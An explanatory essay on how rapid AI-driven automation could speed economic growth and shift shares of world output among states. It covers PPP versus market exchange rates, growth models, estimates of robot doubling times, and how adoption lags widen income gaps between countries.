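# How rapid automated growth affects the concentration of economic power among states

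## World output, national shares and economic power

Machines have replaced human effort in one job after another for more than two centuries, yet economies still need people for most of their work. Economists, security scholars and AI researchers now ask what would happen among states under full automation, when machines could do essentially all cognitive and physical work at a competitive cost. Three claims come up repeatedly. The first is that growth would become very fast and very uneven, so that a few states would produce most of the world's output. The second is that this concentration would change the pressure for international governance, meaning rules, institutions or shared authority that bind several states. The third is that if a regime (the rules and people that govern a state) no longer has rivals able to defeat it, outgrow it or attract its people, the distribution of power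 may become much more stable, or less. These claims all depend on what a country's share of world output is and what that share allows its government to do.

### Measuring a country's share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces within its borders in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services so that they don't count the steel in a car twice, once at the mill and again at the dealer. A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by the combined GDP of all countries. Calculating this share requires choosing a rate for converting currencies, because American output is measured in dollars and Chinese output in yuan.

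The obvious way to compare countries' output is to convert it at the market exchange rate, the price at which banks trade the two currencies. The alternative is purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that values the same goods equally in both countries. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $6 in Chengdu, the Chinese haircut adds $6 to world output at market rates and $30 at PPP. Goods that are easily traded across borders sell for similar prices everywhere, but haircuts, housing and bus rides are not traded this way and are cheap where wages are low. PPP therefore raises the measured output of poorer countries.

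The effect is large. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market rates and $210.3 trillion at PPP, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the twice-yearly forecast of the International Monetary Fund. National shares change with it:

| | Market exchange rates, 2025 | PPP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.0% | 14.6% |
| China | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| European Union | about 18% | about 14% |
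| India | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| Japan | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| All others | about 32% | about 40% |

The PPP figures for single countries come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). It lists the euro area, 21 of the European Union's 27 members, at 11.4 percent and has no line for the whole union, so the EU row is approximate. Newer forecasts give nearly the same figures at market rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October numbers, puts the United States at $32.64 trillion and China at $21.55 trillion for 2026, or 25.5 and 16.8 percent of world output.

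American output in dollars is the same in both columns because PPP uses American prices as its benchmark. The American share falls from 26.0 to 14.6 percent only because the world total is larger at PPP. China's output is $19.6 trillion at market exchange rates and about $41 trillion at PPP, which implies that Chinese prices average a little under half of American ones.

The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) determines which economy ranks first, and two economists disagreed about it in the autumn of 2026. Paul Krugman, in a lecture at the European Central Bank published as *Economic Size and Economic Power* (2026), preferred PPP, mainly because exchange rates swing too much from year to year to measure something that changes as slowly as the size of an economy. Jeffrey Frankel of Harvard replied that PPP figures also change sharply. They rest on price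 surveys that the World Bank's comparison programme runs every three to six years, with estimates filling the gaps. Frankel's *Europe, the US, and China* (2026) reports that the 2005 survey cut China's estimated output by 40 percent, the next raised it by 21 percent, the 2017 survey cut it by 16 percent and the 2021 survey raised it by 5 percent.

Frankel's deeper objection is that PPP is the right tool for comparing living standards, but not influence abroad. If China and the United States compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, the islanders will care what yuan and dollars buy on the world market, not what they buy in China. That seems right for anything a government must buy, lend or give abroad. It is weaker for what a government buys at home, because it pays its own engineers domestic prices in its own currency. Market rates are therefore probably the better default for measuring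 leverage over other states, and PPP the better guide to how much a country can make for itself. The American economy is still about 50% larger than China's at market rates, but China's passed it at PPP in 2017.

### Where output is located and who owns it

GDP counts production by where it takes place, while gross national income counts the resulting income by where its recipients are resident. The two can differ a good deal.

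Suppose a South Korean company builds a factory in Poland that adds $100 million of value a year, of which $60 million goes to Polish workers, $10 million to the Polish treasury and $30 million to the owners in Korea. Polish GDP rises by $100 million and Korean GDP does not change, but Polish national income rises by $70 million and Korean national income by $30 million. If the company then replaces nearly all the workers with robots it owns, so that wages fall to $10 million and profit rises to $80 million, Polish GDP stays the same but Polish income from the factory falls from $70 million to $20 million.

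Automation thus widens the gap between the two measures wherever foreigners own the machines, possibly by a great deal. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a world in which the United States leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so the essay predicts that most manufacturing will stay outside it too, with American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German plants. It is much less clear who would collect the income. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but competition among several would lower prices and leave most of the gains with the German firms. The essay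 leaves open whether American owners might then buy up much of the world's physical capital.

The location and ownership of factories give states different kinds of power. The host government can tax and police a factory on its territory, while the owner's government may be able to order a halt to its software updates or spare parts. A country's national income could rise greatly from factories its firms own abroad while its share of world GDP hardly changed.

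### When automated goods become cheap

GDP combines robots and nursing care by multiplying the quantity of each by its price and adding the results. This works tolerably while relative prices change slowly, but badly when one group of goods becomes ten or a hundred times cheaper to make.

Suppose country A makes 100 robots a year, country B provides 100 units of nursing care, and each robot and each unit of care sells for $1,000. Each country has half of the world's output. Then A's productivity rises tenfold. It makes 1,000 robots, and the price falls to $100 because buyers spend the same total on robots as before. At current prices A's output is still worth $100,000, and its share is still 50 percent. At the old prices its output is worth $1,000,000, and its share is 91 percent. If the price fell further, to $50, A's share at current prices would shrink to a third, although A made ten times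 as many robots as before.

All of these percentages are correct. The share at current prices shows what A could buy from B by selling its output, and the share at old prices shows roughly how much A's production has changed. Economists already disagree about a milder version of this problem in Europe. By standard measures, the American economy has grown faster than the European one since 2000. Krugman argues that part of the difference arises because America specialises more in technology, which raises its measured growth, but Europeans also get the cheaper devices, so living standards need not diverge. Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, answer that a series of PPP comparisons, each at its own year's prices, cannot measure growth at all. By the same reasoning, a series of A's shares at current prices would show no change in the years when A's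 factories multiplied.

This is why some authors count physical things instead, such as electricity, steel, chips, robots or the stock of machines that can build more machines. China's economy is about two thirds the size of America's at market rates and about a third larger at PPP, but it generates twice as much electricity as America, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. Forethought likewise looks at physical capital in an essay on whether a single company could outproduce the world. It argues that a monopoly on machine thinking is not enough, because thinking needs factories and equipment to act through. In its example, a company starts with $1 trillion of equipment that copies itself every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought doubts that equipment could copy itself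 this fast soon after AGI, though a later note to the essay treats this as more plausible.

Physical counts are also flawed, because they cannot be added into a single total without weights, which are usually prices. A kilowatt-hour used in an aluminium smelter and one used in a data centre are the same amount of energy but contribute very differently to what a state can do. For a fully automated world, it is safer to report both a share of GDP, stating the prices used, and a few physical quantities relevant to the question.

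### Economic power

Economic power is a state's ability to get other states to act by giving or withholding goods, money or technology. Economists call the study of its use geoeconomics. In *Geoeconomics*, Maggiori (2026) traces this power to the trade and financial relationships a dominant country already has. A country that made half of the world's goods but traded with nobody would have no economic power in this sense, because it would have nothing to withhold, though it might be formidable in war.

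Size gives a state leverage because a break in trade hurts the smaller economy more. American output is about eleven times Canadian output at PPP. If a rupture cost each country the same sum, Canada's loss would be about eleven times as large relative to its output, and both governments know this when they negotiate. *Geoeconomics, Part I* (Krugman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has relied on this sort of asymmetry, using tariffs or threats of them to try to make Denmark give up Greenland and Brazil let its former president Jair Bolsonaro go free.

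But a large share does not guarantee compliance, because the other side in a dispute may be able to get what it needs elsewhere, and some irreplaceable things come from small economies or small industries. Iran's economy is tiny beside America's, yet Iran can close the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states ship their oil. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF expected oil prices to rise by nearly 41 percent in 2026, and that its forecast assumed shipments through the strait would resume by March. Rare earth minerals are a very small part of Chinese GDP but one of China's strongest sources of leverage. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for the advanced chips that China wants, and it needs critical minerals whose supply China dominates, so each government can hurt the other. The Council on Foreign Relations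 expects some countries that gain little from AI overall to still have leverage because they control an input that nobody else can supply.

A large share of world output also gives a state power only if its government can use it. The European Union's economy is comparable in size to China's at market exchange rates, but 27 governments decide what to do with it. They can achieve a lot when they mostly act together. Krugman credits their combined aid with enabling Ukraine to stymie Russia, which Latvia's aid alone could not have done. The table of shares is therefore a poor ranking of powers, but it roughly shows how much each government could offer, and how much disruption it could withstand, if it chose to press others.

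### Concentration among states

World output can become concentrated in a few states without becoming concentrated in a few firms or people, and the reverse can also happen. Thousands of competing companies, none of them large, might together make 60 percent of the world's goods in one country. Or a single company might own half of the world's machines and run them in fifty countries, so that income would go to its shareholders while each country's share of output stayed the same. A state gains power from such a company only to the extent that its government can tax or direct the company.

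Growth can also be concentrated for a time. In the same October forecasts, 32 countries account for 95 percent of world growth in 2026, down from 54 in the April forecasts. The IMF attributed the change to the energy shock of the Iran war and to demand for AI equipment. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for that equipment. But one year's growth is a poor guide to output in twenty years, and even when growth is concentrated in a few countries, the largest of them can lose share of world output.

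A little algebra shows why. Write *s* for a country's share, *g* for its growth rate and *G* for the growth rate of the world. The share then changes each year by approximately

*s* × (*g* − *G*).

If every country grows at the same rate, no country's share of world output changes, however fast that rate is. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times its size after a century of 30 percent growth in both. In its October forecasts, reported in SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*, the IMF expected the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2026, China's by 4.5 percent and the world's by 3.1 percent. At those rates, the American share at PPP would fall by about 0.12 percentage points over the year and the Chinese share would rise by about 0.27. A boom in AI investment has so far not been enough to raise the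 American share on this measure.

Fast growth alone therefore does not concentrate economic power; countries must also differ in some way. One difference is timing. If two equal economies grow at 3 percent a year and one jumps to 20 percent five years before the other, it will be about 2.1 times as large by the time the other reaches 20 percent, and it will stay that much larger. A lasting difference in growth rates has a greater effect because the gap keeps widening. If one of two equal economies grows at 10 percent a year and the other at 5 percent, the first will be four times as large after thirty years. Scale could also widen the gap if larger economies grow faster because they are larger. In that case, even with the same technology and policies, the larger of two countries would pull ahead at an increasing speed.

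## How automating labour could speed up growth

A country's share of world output changes only when its economy grows faster or slower than the world's, so the argument that automation could concentrate economic power starts with what determines growth. At present, the main limit on growth is the number of workers.

In standard growth models, output depends on technology, labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). If a country doubles both its capital and its workforce, its output roughly doubles, because it can build and staff a second copy of every factory. Doubling capital alone does much less. Once every worker is busy running the existing machines, more machines add little, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy.

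Suppose an economy produces $100 a year with $250 of capital. Each year it invests a fifth of its output, or $20, and loses a twentieth of its capital, or $12.50, to wear, so its capital grows by 3 percent. If its capital doubles to $500 but its workforce stays the same, output rises only to $123, on the usual assumption that a 1 percent rise in capital alone raises output by 0.3 percent. Investment is then $24.60 and wear is $25, so growth from adding machines has stopped.

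Real economies keep growing because their populations and technology grow. Output per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Davidson argues that this rate has stayed steady because growth in the number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Over longer periods, growth has sped up. World output growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. In Davidson's account, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children.

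### When factories can make workers

Capable robots run by AGI would let an economy build workers the way it builds machines. A robot or a data centre is itself capital, so everything that produces output can go into a single stock, *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*

Here *Y* is yearly output and *A* is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear, then

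growth rate = *s* × *A* − δ.

In the example, *A* is 0.4 and growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. When capital doubles to $500, output now doubles too, to $200. Investment is then $40 and wear is $25, so growth is still 3 percent, and it stays at that rate however much capital accumulates.

Automation would probably also raise *A* and *s*. Factories that do not depend on human shifts can run day and night, and investors have more reason to build factories they do not have to staff. With *A* at 0.8 and half of output invested, growth is 35 percent a year and output doubles in a little over two years. Writers on the subject usually call growth "explosive" when it exceeds 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent world rate.

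How much automation speeds up growth also depends on the cost of an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that the computing needed to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow more than 30 percent a year with no further technological progress. With higher estimates of how much a brain computes, the cost is ten times as large, and growth would fall short of that rate at 2023 hardware prices, though those prices were halving about every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

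### Growth that speeds up with size

With *A* fixed, growth runs at a constant rate, however fast. It accelerates if *A* rises along with output.

The usual reason to expect automated labour to speed up growth is that it would speed up research. A larger economy can pay for more research, and with AGI it can pay for AI researchers as well as laboratories. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, total research effort would grow much faster, and a century of technological progress might take less than a decade. Progress would be slower in fields that depend on lengthy experiments, such as drug development. Sustaining exponential growth would also require the number of AI researchers to keep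 rising, as the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows.

Production itself can also raise *A*. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task that firms perform generates data that makes machines better at it. In this model, growth becomes explosive once output is also invested in new capital, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

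Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth accelerates if the returns on physical inputs and the effect of research on productivity add up to more than 1. For the effect of research, they use an estimate that each 1 percent of extra research effort eventually raises American productivity by about 0.32 percent. If doubling all the machines and robots doubles output, the returns are 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would fail to accelerate only if the returns fell to 0.68 or below, which could happen if land or minerals became scarce enough.

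With a figure of 0.32, each doubling of output raises *A* by about 25 percent, assuming that the benefits of research arrive promptly. If *A* starts at 0.4 and half of output is invested, capital grows by 15 percent a year at first, 20 percent after output has doubled once, 26 percent after two doublings and 34 percent after three. Output grows faster than capital because each machine also produces more. The equations give infinite output at a finite date, so some limit missing from the model must take hold before then.

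Whether growth accelerates matters more for the balance among states than how fast it is. Suppose two countries have the same policies, but one is twice the size of the other. If *A* is constant, both grow at the same rate and the larger keeps its two thirds of their joint output. If *A* instead depends on each country's own output, the larger country's capital grows by, say, 20 percent while the smaller one's grows by 15, and the gap in growth rates keeps widening. The argument that one country could outgrow all the others is based on this widening gap, so it depends on each country learning mainly from its own production and research. If ideas cross borders quickly, *A* rises with world output in every country, and the two again grow at the same rate.

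### Binder's input-output calculation

The formula does not give the productivity of capital in an automated economy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tried to estimate this from industrial records.

Binder began with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. In the calculation, Binder replaced the workers in every industry with robots and computer chips, charged each industry for them, and otherwise kept the production methods of 2017. The calculation assumes no further inventions.

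The last step uses a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. For example, suppose an economy has 100 machines, each of which can make two tonnes of steel or assemble two new machines in a year, and every new machine needs one tonne of steel. If 50 machines make steel and 50 assemble machines, they produce 100 new machines and the economy doubles. If 70 make steel and 30 assemble machines, they produce only 60 new machines and some steel is left over. Binder solved for the mix of all the industries in the table that gives the fastest growth.

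Binder found that physical output would double about once a year. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. If people consumed half of all output and reinvested the rest, both output and consumption would double every 20 months. Today, about four fifths of output goes to consumption.

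The existing economy is far from the fastest-growing mix of production, so its first doubling would take longer than later ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 machines make shoes, which people are unwilling to give up, so only ten can start copying themselves. Those ten become 20 after a year, then 40, 80 and 160 in the following years. The whole economy therefore needs about three and a half years to double, but only another year and a half to double again.

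Binder's simulation of the real transition, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, follows this pattern. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because America makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity grows more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If half of economic output is invested, construction takes half a year and equipment runs around the clock, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If 30 percent is invested and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes just under seven years.

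In a simpler version of the model, investing 13 percent of GDP a year in self-copying factories doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve. Because the much smaller investment delays the doubling by only about seven years, a few determined investors, or a medium-sized state, might be enough to begin the process.

Growth could be faster if firms redesigned production around cheap robot labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months in that case, without new inventions. Part of the gain comes from going back to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which is uneconomical at human wages but makes sense when a robot costs about 8 percent as much as a worker.

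These figures measure physical output. Binder does not convert them into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. An automated economy could double its factories every year while its GDP grew much more slowly, just as the country with a tenfold output of robots saw no change in its share at current prices.

### How quickly robots could multiply

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the doubling time of robots in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which yields about half a dollar of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, so it would need roughly two years to reproduce its equipment. Factories running day and night under AI management would be quicker. The second is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid working three shifts at twice the average pace would do $240,000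 worth of work a year, recovering its price in five months. New factories and rushed construction would make this slower, and cheap AI engineering would make it faster. Both methods gave a doubling time of about a year or less, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

The match with Binder's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with bringing the first method to their attention. They add that growth would accelerate, since manufacturers learn to build robots more cheaply as they build more. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

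Existing supply chains would slow growth at first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Output of robotic arms, an established product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years. The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision reducers, the gearing that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year.

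Denain and Rivière then supposed that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand for them soared. In that case, factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. This is roughly in line with the start of Binder's simulation, which has over 20 million robots at work about four years after full automation. By the eighth year the simulation has hundreds of millions, because robots are by then building the factories that make robots. Denain and Rivière deliberately left that step out, so their figures support the early part of Binder's path but provide little evidence about the rest.

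### Work that machines cannot do

All these estimates assume that machines can do every job that growth requires. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines what happens if they can't. In its model, the least productive tasks limit total output, just as a restaurant with infinitely fast cooks can serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. If AI did all cognitive work, about a third of GDP by cost, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18 percent, because the rest of the economy would be no more productive than before.

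That calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged, including that of the people AI replaces. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain could reach about 80 percent. Binder similarly argues that if factories still needed people for one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

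If that last task always needs people, the 20-fold increase eventually ends and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the task, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. Binder expects AI to have learned the task long before then. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about technology, and input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

It also matters which tasks remain. Binder's fast-growing economy consists mostly of mining, metalworking, construction, machinery and power, so people could still do the nursing, teaching and courtroom work without slowing it. But physical work may be the hardest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which controlling a body takes ten million times as much computing as thinking. In this example, cognitive work is automated after about 12 years and physical work after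 92. Bara calls the parameters rough, and the gap depends heavily on the assumption that computing grows by 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year, physical work would be automated after about 27 years. Binder replies that people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, including surgery, so robots need a capable controller rather than a better body.

Checking AI's work could be the last task left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, the oversight that people must provide, will hold back growth. But how much oversight to require is partly a choice, and a government that feared falling behind could require less.

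### Construction, materials, regulation and demand

Construction time limits growth even when everything else is plentiful. If a factory takes about as long to build as the economy takes to double, making the machines inside it more productive adds very little to growth. According to Denain and Rivière, new factories can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually take two years or more in the West, although converting an existing car plant is quicker. Binder's fastest estimates assume that AGI removes all regulatory delay. If Western governments kept their permitting rules while China kept building at its present speed, the two would grow at different rates even with the same technology, and their shares of world output would shift.

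Raw materials look like a weaker constraint. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would push the doubling time towards two years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to rise about a thousandfold, and that there is room for roughly a hundred times as much built-up land. But a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so an economy doubling every year could run short of land within a decade.

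Regulation could delay automation for a long time if all the major states agreed on it. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took out both until it gave up the policy in the 1840s. Binder argues that the temptation to allow automation would be greater, since any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. If only some countries restricted automation, output would become more concentrated, because the others would grow without them.

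Demand could still limit growth, since people may not want twice as many goods every year. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that would have to come from new products, rivalry between states or owners reinvesting for its own sake. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, which is plausible in an arms race but much less certain in a wealthy world with little rivalry.

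### Sceptical estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Allowing for tasks that are hard to learn brought the figure below 0.53 percent. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade, which is a fair criticism given how much AI has improved since. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's other choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual rate.

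More recent forecasts are higher but still modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026. Most were members of the public, and the rest were 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. According to the working paper's abstract, the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts. In a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

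Forecasts of 3.5 percent growth and of a yearly doubling differ mainly in whether they assume people will remain necessary for some essential work. Jones and Tonetti are sceptical of explosive growth, yet their model produces it once machines can do everything. It would come before 2060 if machines throughout the economy improved as quickly as they have in the computer industry. If they improved at the pace of private business as a whole, growth would reach only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Forecasts of slow growth therefore depend largely on the expectation that full automation will come late or never. Binder estimates what would follow if full automation came soon, but does not try to show that it will.

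### Growth in late 2026

Growth has not accelerated so far in official figures. The American economy grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, and in October the IMF forecast growth of 2.3 percent for 2026. Output growth is the sum of growth in hours worked and in output per hour, so unless Americans are working much less, productivity cannot be rising much faster than 2 percent a year. Some of the growth comes from building data centres, which adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

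These numbers are evidence that the economy is not following the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two cases, in which growth is already above 4 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. They are weak evidence about what full automation would do. In the slower case, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that growth comes late when tasks depend on one another, because the final bottlenecks remain until the last few tasks are automated. Robot output, factory construction times and the range of physical work that machines can do without help would probably show a speed-up earlier than GDP.

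## Why a delay in adopting technology becomes a larger income gap

When growth is fast, being a few years late matters much more than it used to. Suppose that income per person in one country, the follower, traces the same path as in another, the leader, but *D* years later. This delay is the follower's adoption lag. The leader is then richer by exactly as much as it has grown in the past *D* years. If it grows at a steady rate *g*,

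income ratio = e^(*gD*)

where e is about 2.718 and growth compounds continuously. With a ten-year lag and 2 percent growth, the ratio is e^0.2, or 1.22. With the same lag and 18 percent growth, it is e^1.8, or about 6. The follower is no further behind in years, but each year now contains more growth.

| Leader's growth | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
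| 18 percent a year | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Doubling every year | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

When output doubles every year, a country two years behind another with the same population and policies would produce a quarter as much, or 20% of their combined output. At today's growth rates, the same lag would leave it with 49%.

An income gap that comes only from delay stops widening once the follower grows as fast as the leader. While both grow at 18 percent, the ratio of their incomes stays at 6. If the leader then slows to 2 percent, the follower still has ten years of 18 percent growth ahead, and the ratio falls to 2.7 after five years and 1.22 after ten. So if a shortage of land or energy eventually slowed every economy, a gap due to delay alone would mostly close.

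The income gap from a lasting difference in growth rates has no such ceiling. If the leader grew at 18 percent and the follower at 16 percent indefinitely, the ratio of their incomes would be only 1.22 after ten years, but 6 after 90 years and 37 after 180. Early in a growth boom, it would be hard to tell a country that started late from one that grows permanently slower, since both fall behind.

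### Latham-Proença's model of the transition

Growth would take time to reach 18 percent, so the gap would open gradually. In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the grantmaker Rafael Latham-Proença estimated how far poorer countries would fall behind during this transition.

The model treats an economy as a long list of necessary tasks. Machines do a fraction *f* of them and people do the rest:

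*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do 40 percent of the tasks, the economy spreads its machines over those tasks and its workers over the other 60 percent. As *f* rises, output depends less on workers and more on machines.

A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. If machine costs fall steadily, few tasks switch at first, then many in quick succession, and finally only the hardest remain, so the automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve. Latham-Proença assumed that the leading economies complete this curve in 15 years, a guess about midway between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, and that poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. In this scenario, growth in the leading economies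 rises from 2 percent to 18 percent at full automation. Latham-Proença took the 18 percent figure from simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

During the 15 years, the leader is always further up the curve than the follower, so the gap widens every year. Latham-Proença compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France. Two riders thirty seconds apart are separated by many more metres once the road turns downhill. The gap stops widening in year 25, when the follower also reaches full automation. As Latham-Proença (2026) showed in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note to the essay, the delay then leaves the follower poorer by a factor of

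e^(*BD*)

where *B* is the increase in the growth rate. With *B* at 16 percentage points and *D* at ten years, this is 4.95. Average income in the developing world would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. This is consistent with the sixfold ratio in the table. A ten-year lag already implied a ratio of 1.22 at the old growth rate, and 1.22 times 4.95 is 6.

Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200, so they produce about $23 trillion a year, or 19 percent of world output at market exchange rates. If all other countries stayed at the frontier and ordinary growth rates were equal, a fivefold shortfall in these countries' output would cut that share to under 5 percent.

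The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a five-year lag, the shortfall is a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.95. With a twenty-year lag it is almost 25, though it takes 35 years to reach that level. If machines take over only half of the tasks people now do, growth in the leading economies reaches 7.7 percent and the shortfall is a factor of 1.8. Latham-Proença considers the central number too fragile to rely on, but thinks that fast growth in the leading economies would turn even a modest delay into a large gap.

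A very fast boom with a long lag is the least convincing combination. In the model, the lag depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in the leading one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years (3.3 halvings) after the leader. If costs halved every 18 months, the lag would be only five years. The progress that speeds up the leader's growth would therefore also shorten the lag. For the lag to stay at ten years in a faster boom, something other than the price of machines would have to hold the poor country back.

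### Why poorer countries would lag

Latham-Proença gives several reasons to expect a lag. Rich economies do more of the cognitive work that AI is best at, such as banking, law and software, while farming and mining matter more in countries like Mali. Robots, self-driving trucks and crop-spraying drones are expensive, and poor countries have less money and pay higher interest. Capital would probably also flow towards the booming economies, making it harder for poor countries to borrow.

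Low wages also make automation less attractive. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, an employer in Seattle saves $15,000 by replacing a $65,000 worker, but an employer in Malawi loses $48,000 by replacing a $2,000 worker. The example exaggerates the difference, because workers in poorer countries also tend to produce less. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle does, but also processes fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs much less than the wages do.

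The fourth reason is that machines need other things to be useful, such as reliable electricity, internet connections and managers who can reorganise a firm. A Chinese car plant that already has robots can easily add more, while Zambia has no car plants to put them in.

These obstacles could reduce a country's eventual gain from automation as well as delay it. Large parts of the world still do not use electricity or computers to their full effect, generations after the technologies appeared, so their curves have flattened out well below the leaders'. If a follower automated only three quarters of the tasks that people now do and grew at 12.1 percent, while the leader automated everything and grew at 18 percent, the income ratio would double about every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted. Latham-Proença acknowledges that weak institutions or a lack of complementary equipment could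 make the eventual boost smaller as well as later, and that no value of *D* can represent this. A smaller boost would create a lasting difference in growth rates, so the income ratio would no longer have a ceiling.

### The first Great Divergence

After 1800, industrialising countries pulled away from the others in what historians call the Great Divergence. Coefficient Giving puts Britain's income per person at roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and 25 times today. The 1800 figure is rough because there are no direct estimates for Mali before 1950. If Mali had simply followed Britain's path after a delay, with incomes growing 2 percent a year, the delay would have to be about 160 years to produce a 25-fold gap. Cars and telephones reached Mali after a much shorter delay, so the late arrival of technology cannot be the whole explanation.

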